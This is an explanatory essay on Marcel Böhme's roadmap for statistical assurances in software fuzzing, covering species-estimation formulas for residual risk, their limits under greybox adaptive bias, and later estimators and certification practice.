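# Marcel Böhme's "Assurances in Software Testing: A Roadmap" and the estimation of residual risk and reachability

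## The question the paper asks, and why tests can be treated as samples

"Assurances in Software Testing: A Roadmap" is a five-page paper by Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist then at Monash University in Australia. He first posted it in July 2018, and it appeared in 2019 in the New Ideas and Emerging Results track of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Böhme argues that a long automated test run is a statistical sample of what a program does. A run that finds no bug should therefore produce a number with stated conditions, such as an estimated upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error.

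The testing in question is fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer generates inputs for a program, runs the program on each one and checks for crashes or other signs of error. One continuous run is called a campaign, and campaigns are large. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the longer article on which the roadmap builds, reported that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects.

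Fuzzers differ in whether earlier tests affect later ones. A blackbox fuzzer generates every input in the same way, whatever the program does with earlier inputs. A greybox fuzzer records which code each input executes (its coverage), keeps any input that reaches new code, and mutates the kept inputs to make new ones.

The simplest estimators require samples that are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Repeated throws of one die are IID, and so are the results of a blackbox fuzzer. A greybox fuzzer deliberately breaks this condition, since an input it kept earlier raises the odds of reaching neighbouring code later. In the roadmap, Böhme treats correcting for this as an open problem.

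### A stopping decision left to experience

The paper starts with an assessor who used a fuzzer to look for security holes in medical devices. The work was part of certification under IEC 62443-4-2, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the components of industrial control systems. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the assessor stopped when experience suggested it was time.

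Experience gives testers little basis for deciding when to stop a fuzzing campaign. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used greybox fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library found in many browsers. After 12 hours, AFL had generated about 63 million inputs and found about 5,000 distinct paths through the code. It had found no crashes, and no new path for 18 minutes, which suggested that the campaign was near its end. Over the next 12 hours it found only about 150 more paths, but the latest of them was 31 seconds old. A tester could have justified either stopping or continuing at both points. The time since the last discovery is a very poor guide, because it often changed several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude.

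The certification rules have not filled the gap since, at least in their public documents. ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification* certifies products against IEC 62443-4-2. It covers the supplier's development process, the product's security functions and a scan for known vulnerabilities. An earlier version, for embedded devices only, also included something close to fuzzing, a test of whether the device kept working under normal and erroneous network traffic at rates up to a flood. The revision history in the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Component Security Assurance* (2019) shows that this test was removed in August 2019.

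The same document uses the phrase "allowable residual risk" for known security issues, and the amount allowed varies with the certification level. Böhme's residual risk instead concerns bugs that nobody has found yet. The public scheme gives neither a fuzzing duration nor a probability threshold. The detailed test specifications are sold separately.

IEC 62443-4-1, a companion standard on secure development, still includes fuzzing, and regulators refer to it there. In non-binding guidance from February 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends that manufacturers submit details and evidence of fuzz testing. For penetration tests, in which people try to break into the product, the FDA also asks that the report include the duration of testing. It does not ask for the duration of fuzzing, and its recommendations on testing set no minimum running time or acceptable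 level of remaining risk. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a methodology for evaluating products against IEC 62443-4-2, does not prescribe tools for vulnerability testing.

Bureau Veritas, a certification company, recently assessed the Linux system of the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), a project that maintains Linux for industrial use. According to CIP, the company fuzzed four network protocols with a commercial tool called Defensics, "and the results show PASS". *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 SVV-3 testing* (Kumar, 2026) summarizes the vulnerability tests and lists the same tool, but gives no running time and no estimate of what the fuzzer might have missed. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether the fuzzer ran for ten minutes or ten weeks.

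Böhme breaks the assessor's problem into four questions:

- Residual risk: if the campaign has found no bug, how likely is the next input to expose one?
- Cost against benefit: how much would that risk fall, or coverage rise, if the fuzzer ran for longer?
- Testability: how hard is this program to fuzz in the first place?
- Effectiveness: how many bugs could this fuzzer ever find in this program, given unlimited time?

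With answers to these, the assessor could report an estimate of the remaining risk, and the certification company could set a different threshold for each level of certificate. The certificate could then include a statistical guarantee and the conditions under which it holds. However, the roadmap does not develop the four equally, and it gives no formula for testability.

### Inputs as individuals, behaviours as species

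Ecologists surveying a forest face the same problem as the assessor. One rainforest survey, which Yves Basset and colleagues published in *Science* in 2012, collected 129,494 arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and sorted them into 6,144 species. The survey missed some species because they were too rare to turn up. Ecologists want to know how many it missed, and how likely the next animal in the trap is to belong to one of them. Biostatisticians have spent decades developing estimators for both quantities. Böhme proposes applying these estimators to software testing, under the name STADS (software testing and analysis as discovery of species).

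In this analogy, the forest is the set of inputs the fuzzer can generate, and each generated input is one individual. "Input" is meant broadly and includes files, network messages, environment variables, configuration and the order in which threads run.

The fuzzer is the sampler, the counterpart of the ecologist's nets and traps. Just as a net does not hold insects smaller than its mesh, a fuzzer that produces only valid files will never trigger a bug that needs an invalid one. A fuzzer for phone apps that cannot simulate a low battery will likewise miss any bug that appears only when the battery is low. Every estimate therefore applies only to what the particular fuzzer can generate.

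A species is a set of inputs that share some discrete behaviour. The tester chooses the behaviour, such as executing a particular statement, following a particular path, or crashing in a particular way. A dynamic analysis, a tool that observes the program while it runs, then identifies the species of each input. For example, gcov lists the statements that an input executes, and AddressSanitizer detects memory errors. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, Böhme combined two analyses, so a species was defined by both the path an input took and whether it crashed.

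An input follows only one path but executes many statements, so when statements are the species, an input, unlike a beetle, can belong to several at once. STADS uses the multinomial model when each input belongs to one species and the Bernoulli product model when it can belong to several. Both models require that the same input always show the same behaviour. If a program's behaviour depends on thread timing, the tester has to count the timing as part of the input.

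The fuzzer's search space contains $S$ species, and $p_i$ is the probability that a generated input belongs to species $i$. After $n$ inputs, $X_i$ is the number that belonged to species $i$. The campaign has discovered species $i$ if $X_i$ is at least 1, and $S(n)$ is the number of species discovered after $n$ inputs. The tester can count $n$, the $X_i$ and $S(n)$, but does not know the probabilities $p_i$ and often does not know $S$.

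Böhme connects what testing has found to what it hasn't through a hypothesis from ecology, that nearly all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered. A path that turned up only once, after a long wait, gives some indication of how many similarly rare paths remain undiscovered, while a path that ten million inputs have taken reveals almost nothing about paths that no input has taken.

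The same model supplies a candidate measure for testability, which the roadmap lacks. In STADS it is evenness, a standard index in ecology:

$$J = \frac{H}{\ln S}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is Shannon entropy, and $J$ runs from 0 to 1. If a program has two paths and half of all inputs take each, $J$ is 1. If 90% take one path and 10% the other, $J$ is 0.47. The lower the evenness, the more inputs a campaign needs to exercise most of the program's behavior. For very uneven programs, Böhme suggests that symbolic execution, which works out from the code what input would lead to a given branch, may be more appropriate than random generation. However, the $p_i$ depend on the fuzzer as well as the program, so $J$ measures how hard a program is for one particular fuzzer and would differ for another.

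### Rushby's objection

All this assumes that results on tested inputs are evidence about untested ones. John Rushby set out the argument against this in a 1993 report for NASA on the validation of airborne systems. Physical systems mostly behave continuously. A beam that holds at one load will hold at a slightly smaller one, so an engineer can test a few points and infer the rest. Software is discontinuous, because changing a single bit of the input can send the program down another branch, into code that no test has executed. On this view, even a billion successful tests provide no evidence about an untested input.

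Böhme considers the counterexample of a program with a branch that inputs take with extremely small probability. Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and fails only if the number equals one particular value. A fuzzer that draws numbers uniformly has a chance of $2^{-64}$ per input, about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, of hitting that value. At a million inputs a second, the expected wait is about 585,000 years. Until then, every test takes the harmless branch, and the sample contains no evidence of the other one.

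Part of Böhme's reply is that the statistics do not require continuity. Continuity would matter if the tester were using a program's behaviour on one input to predict its behaviour on neighbouring inputs. Instead, the tester uses a random sample to draw conclusions about the population it came from, as a pollster does, and a pollster does not need people on the same street to vote alike. STADS also makes no assumption about how many species there are, how their probabilities are distributed or where they sit in the input space. It does assume that the probabilities $p_i$ stay roughly fixed during the campaign.

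This reply works well for probabilities but badly for totals.

 

In the 64-bit example, a tester can correctly report that the next random input is very unlikely to do anything new. Even an estimate of zero would be off by only $5 \times 10^{-20}$. But the tester would be wrong to report that the program has only one behaviour, because it has two, and no calculation on the sample could have revealed the second. The small probability also doesn't protect against an attacker who reads the code and enters the number that triggers the failure.

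Estimates of totals therefore depend heavily on the other part of the reply, that typical programs do not resemble the counterexample. Their rare behaviours vary in how rare they are, so the ones already seen help predict the ones still missing. This is an empirical claim, not a proof. For the evidence in STADS, Böhme ran AFL on six security-critical open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and both improved as the campaigns went on, even though AFL is a greybox fuzzer and does not sample from a fixed distribution.

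Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolated coverage for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling, and from the first hour onward the forecasts were accurate to within about a percentage point. Still, Rushby's argument would lead one to expect this kind of sudden opening into a large stretch of untested code.

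The experiments are also limited because they compare an estimate with what a longer campaign finds, and more computing time would hardly help. A branch with a probability of $2^{-64}$ would not have been found in all 8.2 months, so an estimator that missed it would have scored just as well.

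## What can be said after a test run that finds no bug

Suppose a blackbox fuzzer has run $n$ = 1,000,000 inputs through a program without exposing an error, and the tester has recorded the path of each input. The inputs took $S(n)$ = 980 different paths, which are the species here. Of these, $f_1$ = 20 appeared exactly once (the singletons) and $f_2$ = 10 exactly twice (the doubletons). The formulas in the roadmap need no other measurements.

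### Estimating what is still unseen

The discovery probability $U(n)$ is the probability that the next input belongs to a species that no input has shown so far. Böhme estimates it with the Good–Turing estimator (the hat marks an estimate):

$$\hat U(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In the example this is 20 / 1,000,000, or one in 50,000, so the tester should expect to run about 50,000 more inputs before finding a new path.

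If the million inputs are shuffled, the last one has a 20 in a million chance of being a singleton, an input whose path no other input took. Because the inputs are IID, their order carries no information, so this also estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next input will take a new path.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the estimator during the Second World War, while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a three-letter group from a codebook, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group the codebreakers had already seen. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, includes a toy simulation of this. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next message would use a new group was 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new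 group.

For the total number of species, Böhme uses a formula that the biostatistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

$$\hat S = S(n) + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The second term, written $\hat f_0$, estimates how many species the campaign has missed. Here it is 400 / 20 = 20, so the fuzzer could reach about 1,000 paths and has found 98% of them.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare species are equally rare, each turning up $\lambda$ times on average in a campaign of this length. The numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. The counts of species seen once and twice give $\lambda = 2f_2/f_1$, which is 1 in the example, so the number seen zero times is $f_1/\lambda$ = 20. Real species are not equally rare, and the very rare ones add to the unseen total without adding much to $f_1$ or $f_2$. Chao's formula is therefore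 a lower bound on the number of species, as Böhme explains in STADS but not in the roadmap. The 98% is better read as "98% at most", and even that depends on small counts. If 5 paths had turned up twice instead of 10, the estimate of unseen paths would be 40. If none had, the formula would divide by zero, and the roadmap's substitute, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$, would give 190.

In a small trial in The Fuzzing Book, a random fuzzer had exercised 66 distinct sets of statements in Python's HTML parser after 200,000 inputs. Chao's formula gave an estimated total of 73.2. Another 200,000 inputs brought the count to 72.

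Böhme's remaining formulas forecast what $m^*$ more inputs would bring. Both rest on the probability $q$ that each unseen species gets if they share the discovery probability equally:

$$q = \frac{f_1}{n\hat f_0+f_1}$$

The expected number of new species is then

$$\hat f_0\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^{m^*}\bigr)$$

and the discovery probability falls to

$$\frac{f_1}{n}\,(1-q)^{m^*+1}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.00002 / 20, or one in a million. A further million inputs would miss each path with probability 0.37, so the fuzzer should find 63% of the 20, or about 12.6 new paths. The discovery probability would then fall to 37% of its old value, about 0.0000074.

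In STADS, Böhme also gives a formula for the number of inputs needed to reach a chosen coverage. Going from 98% to 99% of the paths would take about 693,000 more inputs. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond twice the sample size, because the errors grow the further they extrapolate.

### From new behaviour to bugs

These formulas don't include bugs. To account for them, Böhme splits every path into two species, one for inputs that follow the path and expose an error, and one for inputs that follow it without exposing an error. The campaign exposed no error, so all the error-exposing species are still undiscovered, and the split doesn't change $f_1$ or $f_2$. Any input that exposes an error next must belong to an undiscovered species. The residual risk therefore can't exceed the discovery probability, which the tester estimates at 0.00002. The argument also covers a bug on a path the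 campaign has already exercised, such as a division that fails only when one variable is zero.

The bound is loose because most new behaviour is harmless. It gets looser when an input can belong to many species. If the species are blocks of code, a single unusual input may reach hundreds of new ones. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that in this case $f_1/n$ estimates the coverage rate, the expected number of new coverage elements in the next input. The coverage rate isn't a probability, since it can exceed 1. In their illustration, the first input covers 23 elements, so the estimate is 23.

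They correct for this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons themselves. In a 24-hour blackbox campaign on FreeType, a font library, 425 singletons came from 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then generated as many inputs as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of them reached new code. In blackbox campaigns on four programs with bugs to find, the average relative error of $f_1/n$ as an estimate of the probability of finding a new bug ranged from 124 to 3,557. The corrected estimator's error ranged from 38 to 348. Much of the remaining error comes from the difference between finding new behaviour and finding a new bug.

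### The estimates in real campaigns

In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the time since the last new path gave the tester no sensible reason to stop or continue. Böhme's extended version of AFL displayed the estimates alongside it:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 |
| Doubletons | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7·10⁻⁶ | 8·10⁻⁷ |
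| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | 15 min 9 s |

This is much more useful. A tester would probably carry on at 12 hours and could reasonably stop at 24.

The forecasts would have been less accurate. From the 12-hour counts, the formulas predict about 370 new paths by hour 24 and a discovery probability of about 5·10⁻⁶, but AFL found about 150 new paths and the estimated probability fell to 8·10⁻⁷. A plausible cause is that when an input finds a new path, many of its mutants follow the same path, so singletons (paths exercised only once) are soon exercised again.

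The 8.2 months of fuzzing in STADS consisted of ten 100-hour campaigns on each of the six programs. Nobody knows the true total number of paths in these programs, so Böhme compared Chao's estimate of the total with each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours. The estimate came within 10% of that value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. Measured this way, the bias had to approach zero by the end of the campaign.

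The XML library libxml2 provides a better test because Böhme ran those campaigns for 800 hours. At 48 hours they had found 6,672 paths on average, an estimated 67.3% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 9,900. By 800 hours they had found 10,846 on average, so the estimated total was too low, as one would expect of a lower bound.

Böhme could check the short-range forecasts against what the fuzzer went on to find. From 18 hours onward, forecasts of the number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual number. But some campaigns had nearly stopped finding new paths by then. The campaign on a JSON parser had found 2,612 paths by hour 6 and only 45 more by hour 48, so a forecast of no change would also have been within 2%.

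Böhme checked $f_1/n$ only by comparing the ten campaigns on each program, whose estimates agreed to within an order of magnitude. This agreement shows precision, but all ten estimates could share the same bias.

### What kind of assurance this is

The roadmap gives formulas for point estimates but leaves out the methods STADS lists for putting confidence intervals around them. Those intervals matter because an estimated upper bound can fall below the quantity it is meant to bound. For example, a program might have a single path and a bug triggered by one input in a million. A campaign of a million inputs misses the bug with probability 0.37. If it does, the tester has no singletons and estimates the risk at zero, when it is one in a million.

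The estimate is also not a probability that the program is free of bugs. In STADS, Böhme argues that testing can show "that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood", namely $1-U$, but I would not use that wording on a certificate.

The quantity $1-U$ is the share of the fuzzer's inputs that show familiar behaviour, and a program with a value of 0.99998 can still contain a dozen bugs. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) aimed at a stronger claim, with a theory of how many tests guarantee correctness with a given probability. He contrasted this with predicting future behaviour by sampling. Böhme's number is a prediction of the latter kind, about the next input from the same fuzzer.

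Testers already had another way to make such a prediction. If each input fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ inputs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$. After a million inputs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3·10⁻⁶. This bound is nearly seven times lower than the 2·10⁻⁵ from $f_1/n$. It also comes with a confidence level and doesn't require recording paths.

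This is consistent with Lee and Böhme's remark that discovery probability is the best possible upper bound when the tester does not know which species are bugs. It is the best bound that can never fail, because every undiscovered species might be a bug. But it would take a remarkable coincidence for all the undiscovered species to be bugs when none of the 980 discovered ones is, and a tester who accepts a 5% chance of error can largely discount that possibility.

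Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe how the older bound applies to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was less than one failure per 1,000 demands, which 4,603 simulated demands without a failure establish with 99% confidence. They also calculate how many failure-free demands to require after a failure and a repair, a case the roadmap does not cover. For example, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must pass another 5,635.

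They warn against treating such a bound as the failure rate itself, since the remaining 1% of doubt covers every rate from one failure in 1,000 inputs up to failure on every input. A small failure probability per input also adds up. At 3·10⁻⁶ per input, a device that processes a million inputs fails at least once with probability 0.95.

Böhme writes in the roadmap that "there is no statistical framework available" for quantifying the residual risk of an ongoing campaign. This is wrong for the probability of failure alone. Miller, Morell and colleagues had already published formulas for it in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (1992), and a tester can adjust these formulas when assumptions about the input distribution change. The European Space Agency had also commissioned a report on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*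 (1997). Böhme knew at least part of this literature, because he discusses Miller and colleagues and Littlewood and Wright in STADS, but the roadmap cites neither.

Böhme's complaint is fairer as a description of practice. Littlewood and Ladkin (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, also found little practical guidance for evaluating critical software statistically.

Counting species adds information about the program's other behaviour, whereas the zero-failure bound depends only on $n$. The bound would still be 3·10⁻⁶ if the million inputs had produced 100,000 singletons, although one input in ten would then be showing something new and stopping would look foolish. It also doesn't estimate how many paths remain or how many of them another night of fuzzing would find. An assessor could report both results, since they estimate different quantities from the same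 campaign.

### The conditions attached

Both methods assume IID outcomes, an assumption that may fail for flaky tests, which can pass and then fail on the same program. According to Böhme, if a test's outcome depends on chance, such as the order in which threads run, and the odds stay fixed, the outcomes are still IID and the standard statistics apply. Outcomes that depend on hidden state are not IID. For example, if someone types "1+1" into a calculator app twice without clearing it, the app evaluates "1+11+1" the second time and gives a different answer.

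Böhme suggests telling these apart with the turning point test, which counts the values in a series that are higher than both their neighbours or lower than both. In a random series of distinct values, about two-thirds of the values between the ends are turning points. A series of passes and failures consists almost entirely of ties, though, so the test would need adapting, and Böhme does not explain how.

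To deal with hidden state, Böhme proposes using virtual machines or containers to restore exactly the same state, including that of the operating system, before each test. This makes the statistics valid, but the estimate then excludes any bug that appears only after a device has been running for days, unless the fuzzer treats the whole sequence of events as one input.

The bound also depends on the oracle, which decides whether a behaviour is wrong. AddressSanitizer detects buffer overflows, but a fuzzer without a suitable check won't detect that an input has given an ordinary user administrator rights. The fuzzer may have generated such an input many times and counted it as harmless, so the absence of reported errors doesn't imply that the bug has yet to be triggered. Böhme proposes statistical techniques that allow for a mistaken oracle, and in STADS he calls for better detection tools.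 He compares this limitation to that of formal verification, which proves a program correct only with respect to its specification.

The estimate does not cover bugs that the fuzzer cannot trigger. To address this, Böhme proposes research on extrapolating from the fuzzer's search space to all possible inputs, and on combining estimates from fuzzers that cover separate parts of the input space. STADS suggests one way to extrapolate, based on how ecologists estimate the number of species in a large area from a survey of a smaller one. Testers who limit the size of their inputs might extrapolate to larger inputs in the same way. Böhme left evaluating this idea to future work.

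Finally, the estimate applies only if the attacker's fuzzer and resources are no better than the tester's. Suppose both use the same blackbox fuzzer and the same number of inputs. The probability that the tester finds nothing and the attacker then finds a bug is at most 25%, whatever the failure probability per input. If the attacker runs ten times as many inputs, this probability can reach 72%. Böhme proposes that the certificate state the condition openly, which leaves the buyer of a medical device to judge how well equipped its attackers are likely to be.

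## Estimating residual risk when the fuzzer learns as it runs

The Good–Turing estimate $f_1/n$ and the older bound $3/n$ both assume that the fuzzer's probability of generating each input stays fixed, but a greybox fuzzer is designed to change these probabilities as it runs. The roadmap calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

### How feedback breaks the estimates

Suppose one input in a million passes a certain check, and one in a hundred of those triggers a bug behind it. For a blackbox fuzzer, the chance of triggering the bug is one in 100 million per input, however long it runs. A greybox fuzzer may start with the same chance, but it keeps the first input that passes the check because that input reaches new code. If the fuzzer then generates half its inputs by mutating that one, and the mutants still pass the check, the chance rises to one in 200.

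Neither estimate reflects the change. After a million inputs without an error, $3/n$ is 3·10⁻⁶. If one block of code is behind the check, the input that reached it adds one singleton, which raises $f_1/n$ by 10⁻⁶. The actual risk on the next input is 5·10⁻³.

Residual risk is hard to estimate directly in a greybox campaign because a million error-free inputs are evidence about the odds under which the fuzzer generated them, and those odds no longer apply. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, propose estimating the discovery probability instead, as an upper bound on residual risk. An error-free campaign still keeps reaching new code, which gives the tester some data on the current odds. Strictly, the bound still requires treating a bug as its own species, as the roadmap does.

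"Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing" reports that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" of greybox campaigns. A tester who stops when such an estimate falls below the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

This does not contradict the good results Böhme reported for AFL in STADS, because STADS checked $f_1/n$ only by whether campaigns on the same program agreed.

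*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes the experiments behind the newer finding. The team modified LibFuzzer, a greybox fuzzer, to measure the actual discovery probability, and ran campaigns of up to a billion inputs. They also simulated both kinds of fuzzing. In the greybox simulation, the probability of hitting a given bug rose as the fuzzer added seeds (the inputs it keeps for mutation).

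The team proved, under what Liyanage calls realistic assumptions, that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on. One reason to expect this is that a new seed matters less in a large collection. If the fuzzer in the example chose evenly among 1,000 seeds, the new one would raise the risk only to about 10⁻⁵, which is still about three times the supposed upper bound of 3·10⁻⁶.

### Reset and Mean Local

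The roadmap's suggested remedy comes from ecology. In adaptive cluster sampling, ecologists who find a rare plant in one plot go on to search the neighbouring plots. They find more plants this way, but their sample then contains too many plots from crowded areas. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects the total by giving each observation $y_i$ a weight:

$$\hat T = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the survey includes item $i$, so an item with a 50% chance of inclusion counts twice. Ecologists can work out $\pi_i$ from the survey's rules. For a fuzzer, the chance of reaching a branch depends on every seed it might have kept, and nobody knows those probabilities. The formula also has no term for a branch that no input has reached.

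Böhme pointed out that testers have an advantage over ecologists because they can compare predictions with what happens later in the same campaign, and perhaps adjust for the bias as they go.

Unlike Horvitz–Thompson, the 2021 estimators use the fact that a greybox fuzzer's odds change only when it adds a seed, so each period between additions is a short blackbox campaign. Liyanage describes them as engineering solutions based on intuition, without a full statistical justification.

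The Reset estimator throws away old data. It counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer added its $\alpha$-th most recent seed. With $\alpha = 1$, the count starts again at every new seed. Lee and Böhme give the formula as

$$\hat U_{\text{Reset}} = \frac{f_{1,\alpha}}{n}$$

where $f_{1,\alpha}$ is the number of species seen exactly once in that recent window. The denominator is odd, because $n$ is the length of the whole campaign. Suppose the fuzzer added its last seed after 990,000 of a million inputs, and five blocks have appeared exactly once since then. The formula gives 5·10⁻⁶. Dividing by the 10,000 inputs in the window would give 5·10⁻⁴, a hundred times as much.

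The Mean Local estimator keeps separate records for each seed. For seed $t$, let $q_t$ be the probability that the fuzzer picks it next, $n_t$ the number of times the fuzzer has mutated it, and $f_1^t$ the number of singletons among its mutants. The estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat U_{\text{ML}} = \sum_t q_t\,\hat u_t, \qquad \hat u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_t = 0 \\ 1/(n_t+2) & \text{if } f_1^t = 0 \\ f_1^t/n_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

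The second case prevents a seed without singletons from getting an estimate of zero. Say the fuzzer has three seeds:

- Seed A has a 50% chance of selection, and 10,000 mutations have produced 10 singletons. It contributes 0.0005.
- Seed B has a 30% chance, and 1,000 mutations have produced 20 singletons. It contributes 0.006.
- Seed C is new and has a 20% chance. It contributes 0.2.

The total is about 0.21, and nearly all of it comes from seed C, for which the tester has no data. Lee and Böhme's discussion gives such seeds a value of 0.5 instead of 1, which would halve seed C's share but still leave it as most of the total. The estimate errs on the side of caution. Liyanage reports that in the LibFuzzer experiments, Mean Local almost never fell below the true discovery probability, and its estimates varied the least.

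### Forecasting a longer campaign

The roadmap's forecasting formula treats all unseen species as equally rare, so the discovery probability falls exponentially. Liyanage's greybox data instead followed a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 inputs of billion-input campaigns explained more than 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the discovery probability for most programs.

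The difference matters even for modest forecasts. If the earlier campaign of a million inputs, with an estimated 20 paths remaining, runs for three million more, the roadmap's formula predicts that the discovery probability will fall to 5% of its current value. Under a power law in which the probability halves whenever the campaign doubles in length, it falls only to 25%.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, turned the straight line into a forecasting method in 2024. They forecast the coverage rate as follows:

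1. Take a stretch of the greybox campaign, leaving out its earliest part. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.3$ (a different $\alpha$ from Reset's), a stretch that ends at sample 1,000,000 starts at about sample 16,000.
2. Shuffle the samples in it. The shuffled stretch behaves like a blackbox campaign with the average odds of that period.
3. Estimate the coverage rate at each point of the shuffled stretch from its singletons and doubletons.
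4. Repeat this for stretches ending at other points, fit a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates, and extend the line.

A longer stretch supplies more data but mixes more of the old odds with the new ones.

The team ran thirty week-long campaigns on each of five programs and compared the method with an ecological forecast that ignores adaptive bias. The method's error was at least ten times lower on four of the programs. They also compared the two on a tester's actual task, predicting when the coverage rate will drop to a chosen level. The method did significantly better on three programs, where its predictions came 35% to 77% closer to the target rate.

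### Very rare behaviours

Even without adaptive bias, an estimate can miss a dangerous bug. Some file formats begin with a "magic number", and a program runs most of its code only if that number is right. Böhme compares the behaviours behind such a check to endemic species crowded onto a remote island. He suggests using methods from rare event analysis and from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to model floods and market crashes.

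*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) follows the second suggestion. Differential fuzzing looks for differences in a program's output or behaviour between similar inputs. The paper estimates how likely a longer campaign is to produce a larger difference than any seen so far. This suits bugs that vary in size, but not crashes, which either happen or don't.

Seongmin Lee and Böhme went back to Good–Turing itself in a separate paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They studied the expected missing mass, which is the average discovery probability when each input belongs to one species. If $f_k$ is the number of species seen exactly $k$ times, the following series gives that average almost exactly:

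$$\frac{E[f_1]}{\binom{n}{1}} - \frac{E[f_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[f_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \cdots$$

The first term is the Good–Turing estimate, which is slightly too high on average. The later terms correct it, but in the earlier million-input example the second term is a million times smaller than the first, so the correction is negligible.

Chance variation is a much bigger problem. A count that averages 20 will typically be off by four or five, an error of more than 20%, and using the full series does not reduce this error. Many combinations of the $f_k$ have nearly the same average but vary by different amounts, so Lee and Böhme searched among them for estimators with a lower expected squared error.

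Better combinations of counts can make an estimate steadier, but they can't help with the 64-bit example.

### Counting inputs instead of blocks

In blackbox campaigns Good–Turing tends to err in the opposite direction. When testers count blocks of code, it overstates the risk, which wastes computing time but doesn't give false assurance. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, which Lee and Böhme presented at ICSE in April 2026, starts from a chain of three quantities. Let $X$ be the set of blocks and bugs that the next input will show, and $S_n$ the set already seen. Then

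$$\underbrace{P(X \text{ includes an unseen bug})}_{\text{residual risk}} \;\le\; \underbrace{P(X \setminus S_n \neq \emptyset)}_{\text{discovery probability}} \;\le\; \underbrace{E\,|X \setminus S_n|}_{\text{coverage rate}}$$

Good–Turing estimates the quantity on the right, which is why its first estimate in Lee and Böhme's illustration was 23.

The problem persists after the first few inputs. Most inputs in the illustration follow short paths, and the 100th is the first to enter a rarely visited part of the program, where paths are about 1,000 blocks long. This input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021 and $f_1/n$ from 0.04 to 10.21. If the tester instead counts inputs that contain a singleton, the count rises from 2 to 3 and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03.

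The idea comes from Ma and Chao, whose method was inspired by Chinese quatrains, where characters tend to occur together in a line. A naive implementation has to record which blocks every input executed. Lee and Böhme avoid this by putting the new blocks from each input into a group and crossing a block out when a later input executes it again. The number of groups with blocks left is the number of inputs that contain a singleton. They also use the program's structure to find blocks they can leave out without changing the estimate. This removed 43% of blocks on average, and fuzzing ran 1.8 times as fast.

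They tested the estimator on eight programs from FuzzBench, a widely used benchmark for fuzzers. They ran AFL++ with its coverage feedback switched off, for 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each program. To find the true discovery probability after $n$ inputs, they generated another $n$ and counted how many reached code that the first $n$ had not.

The abstract reports a median error one-fifth of Good–Turing's. This matches the median of the eight programs' error ratios, which range from 2% for the database SQLite to 95% for the image library libpng. The effect on stopping times is just as uneven. The table gives the average time in minutes until the discovery probability, or the estimate of it, first reached a threshold:

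| Program and threshold | True value | Good–Turing | New estimator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQLite, 10⁻³ | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| FreeType, 10⁻⁴ | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| libxml2, 10⁻⁴ | 444.4 | 673.0 | 467.6 |
| zlib, 10⁻⁷ | 240.5 | 692.9 | 551.2 |
| libpng, 10⁻⁷ | 291.7 | 565.1 | 539.3 |

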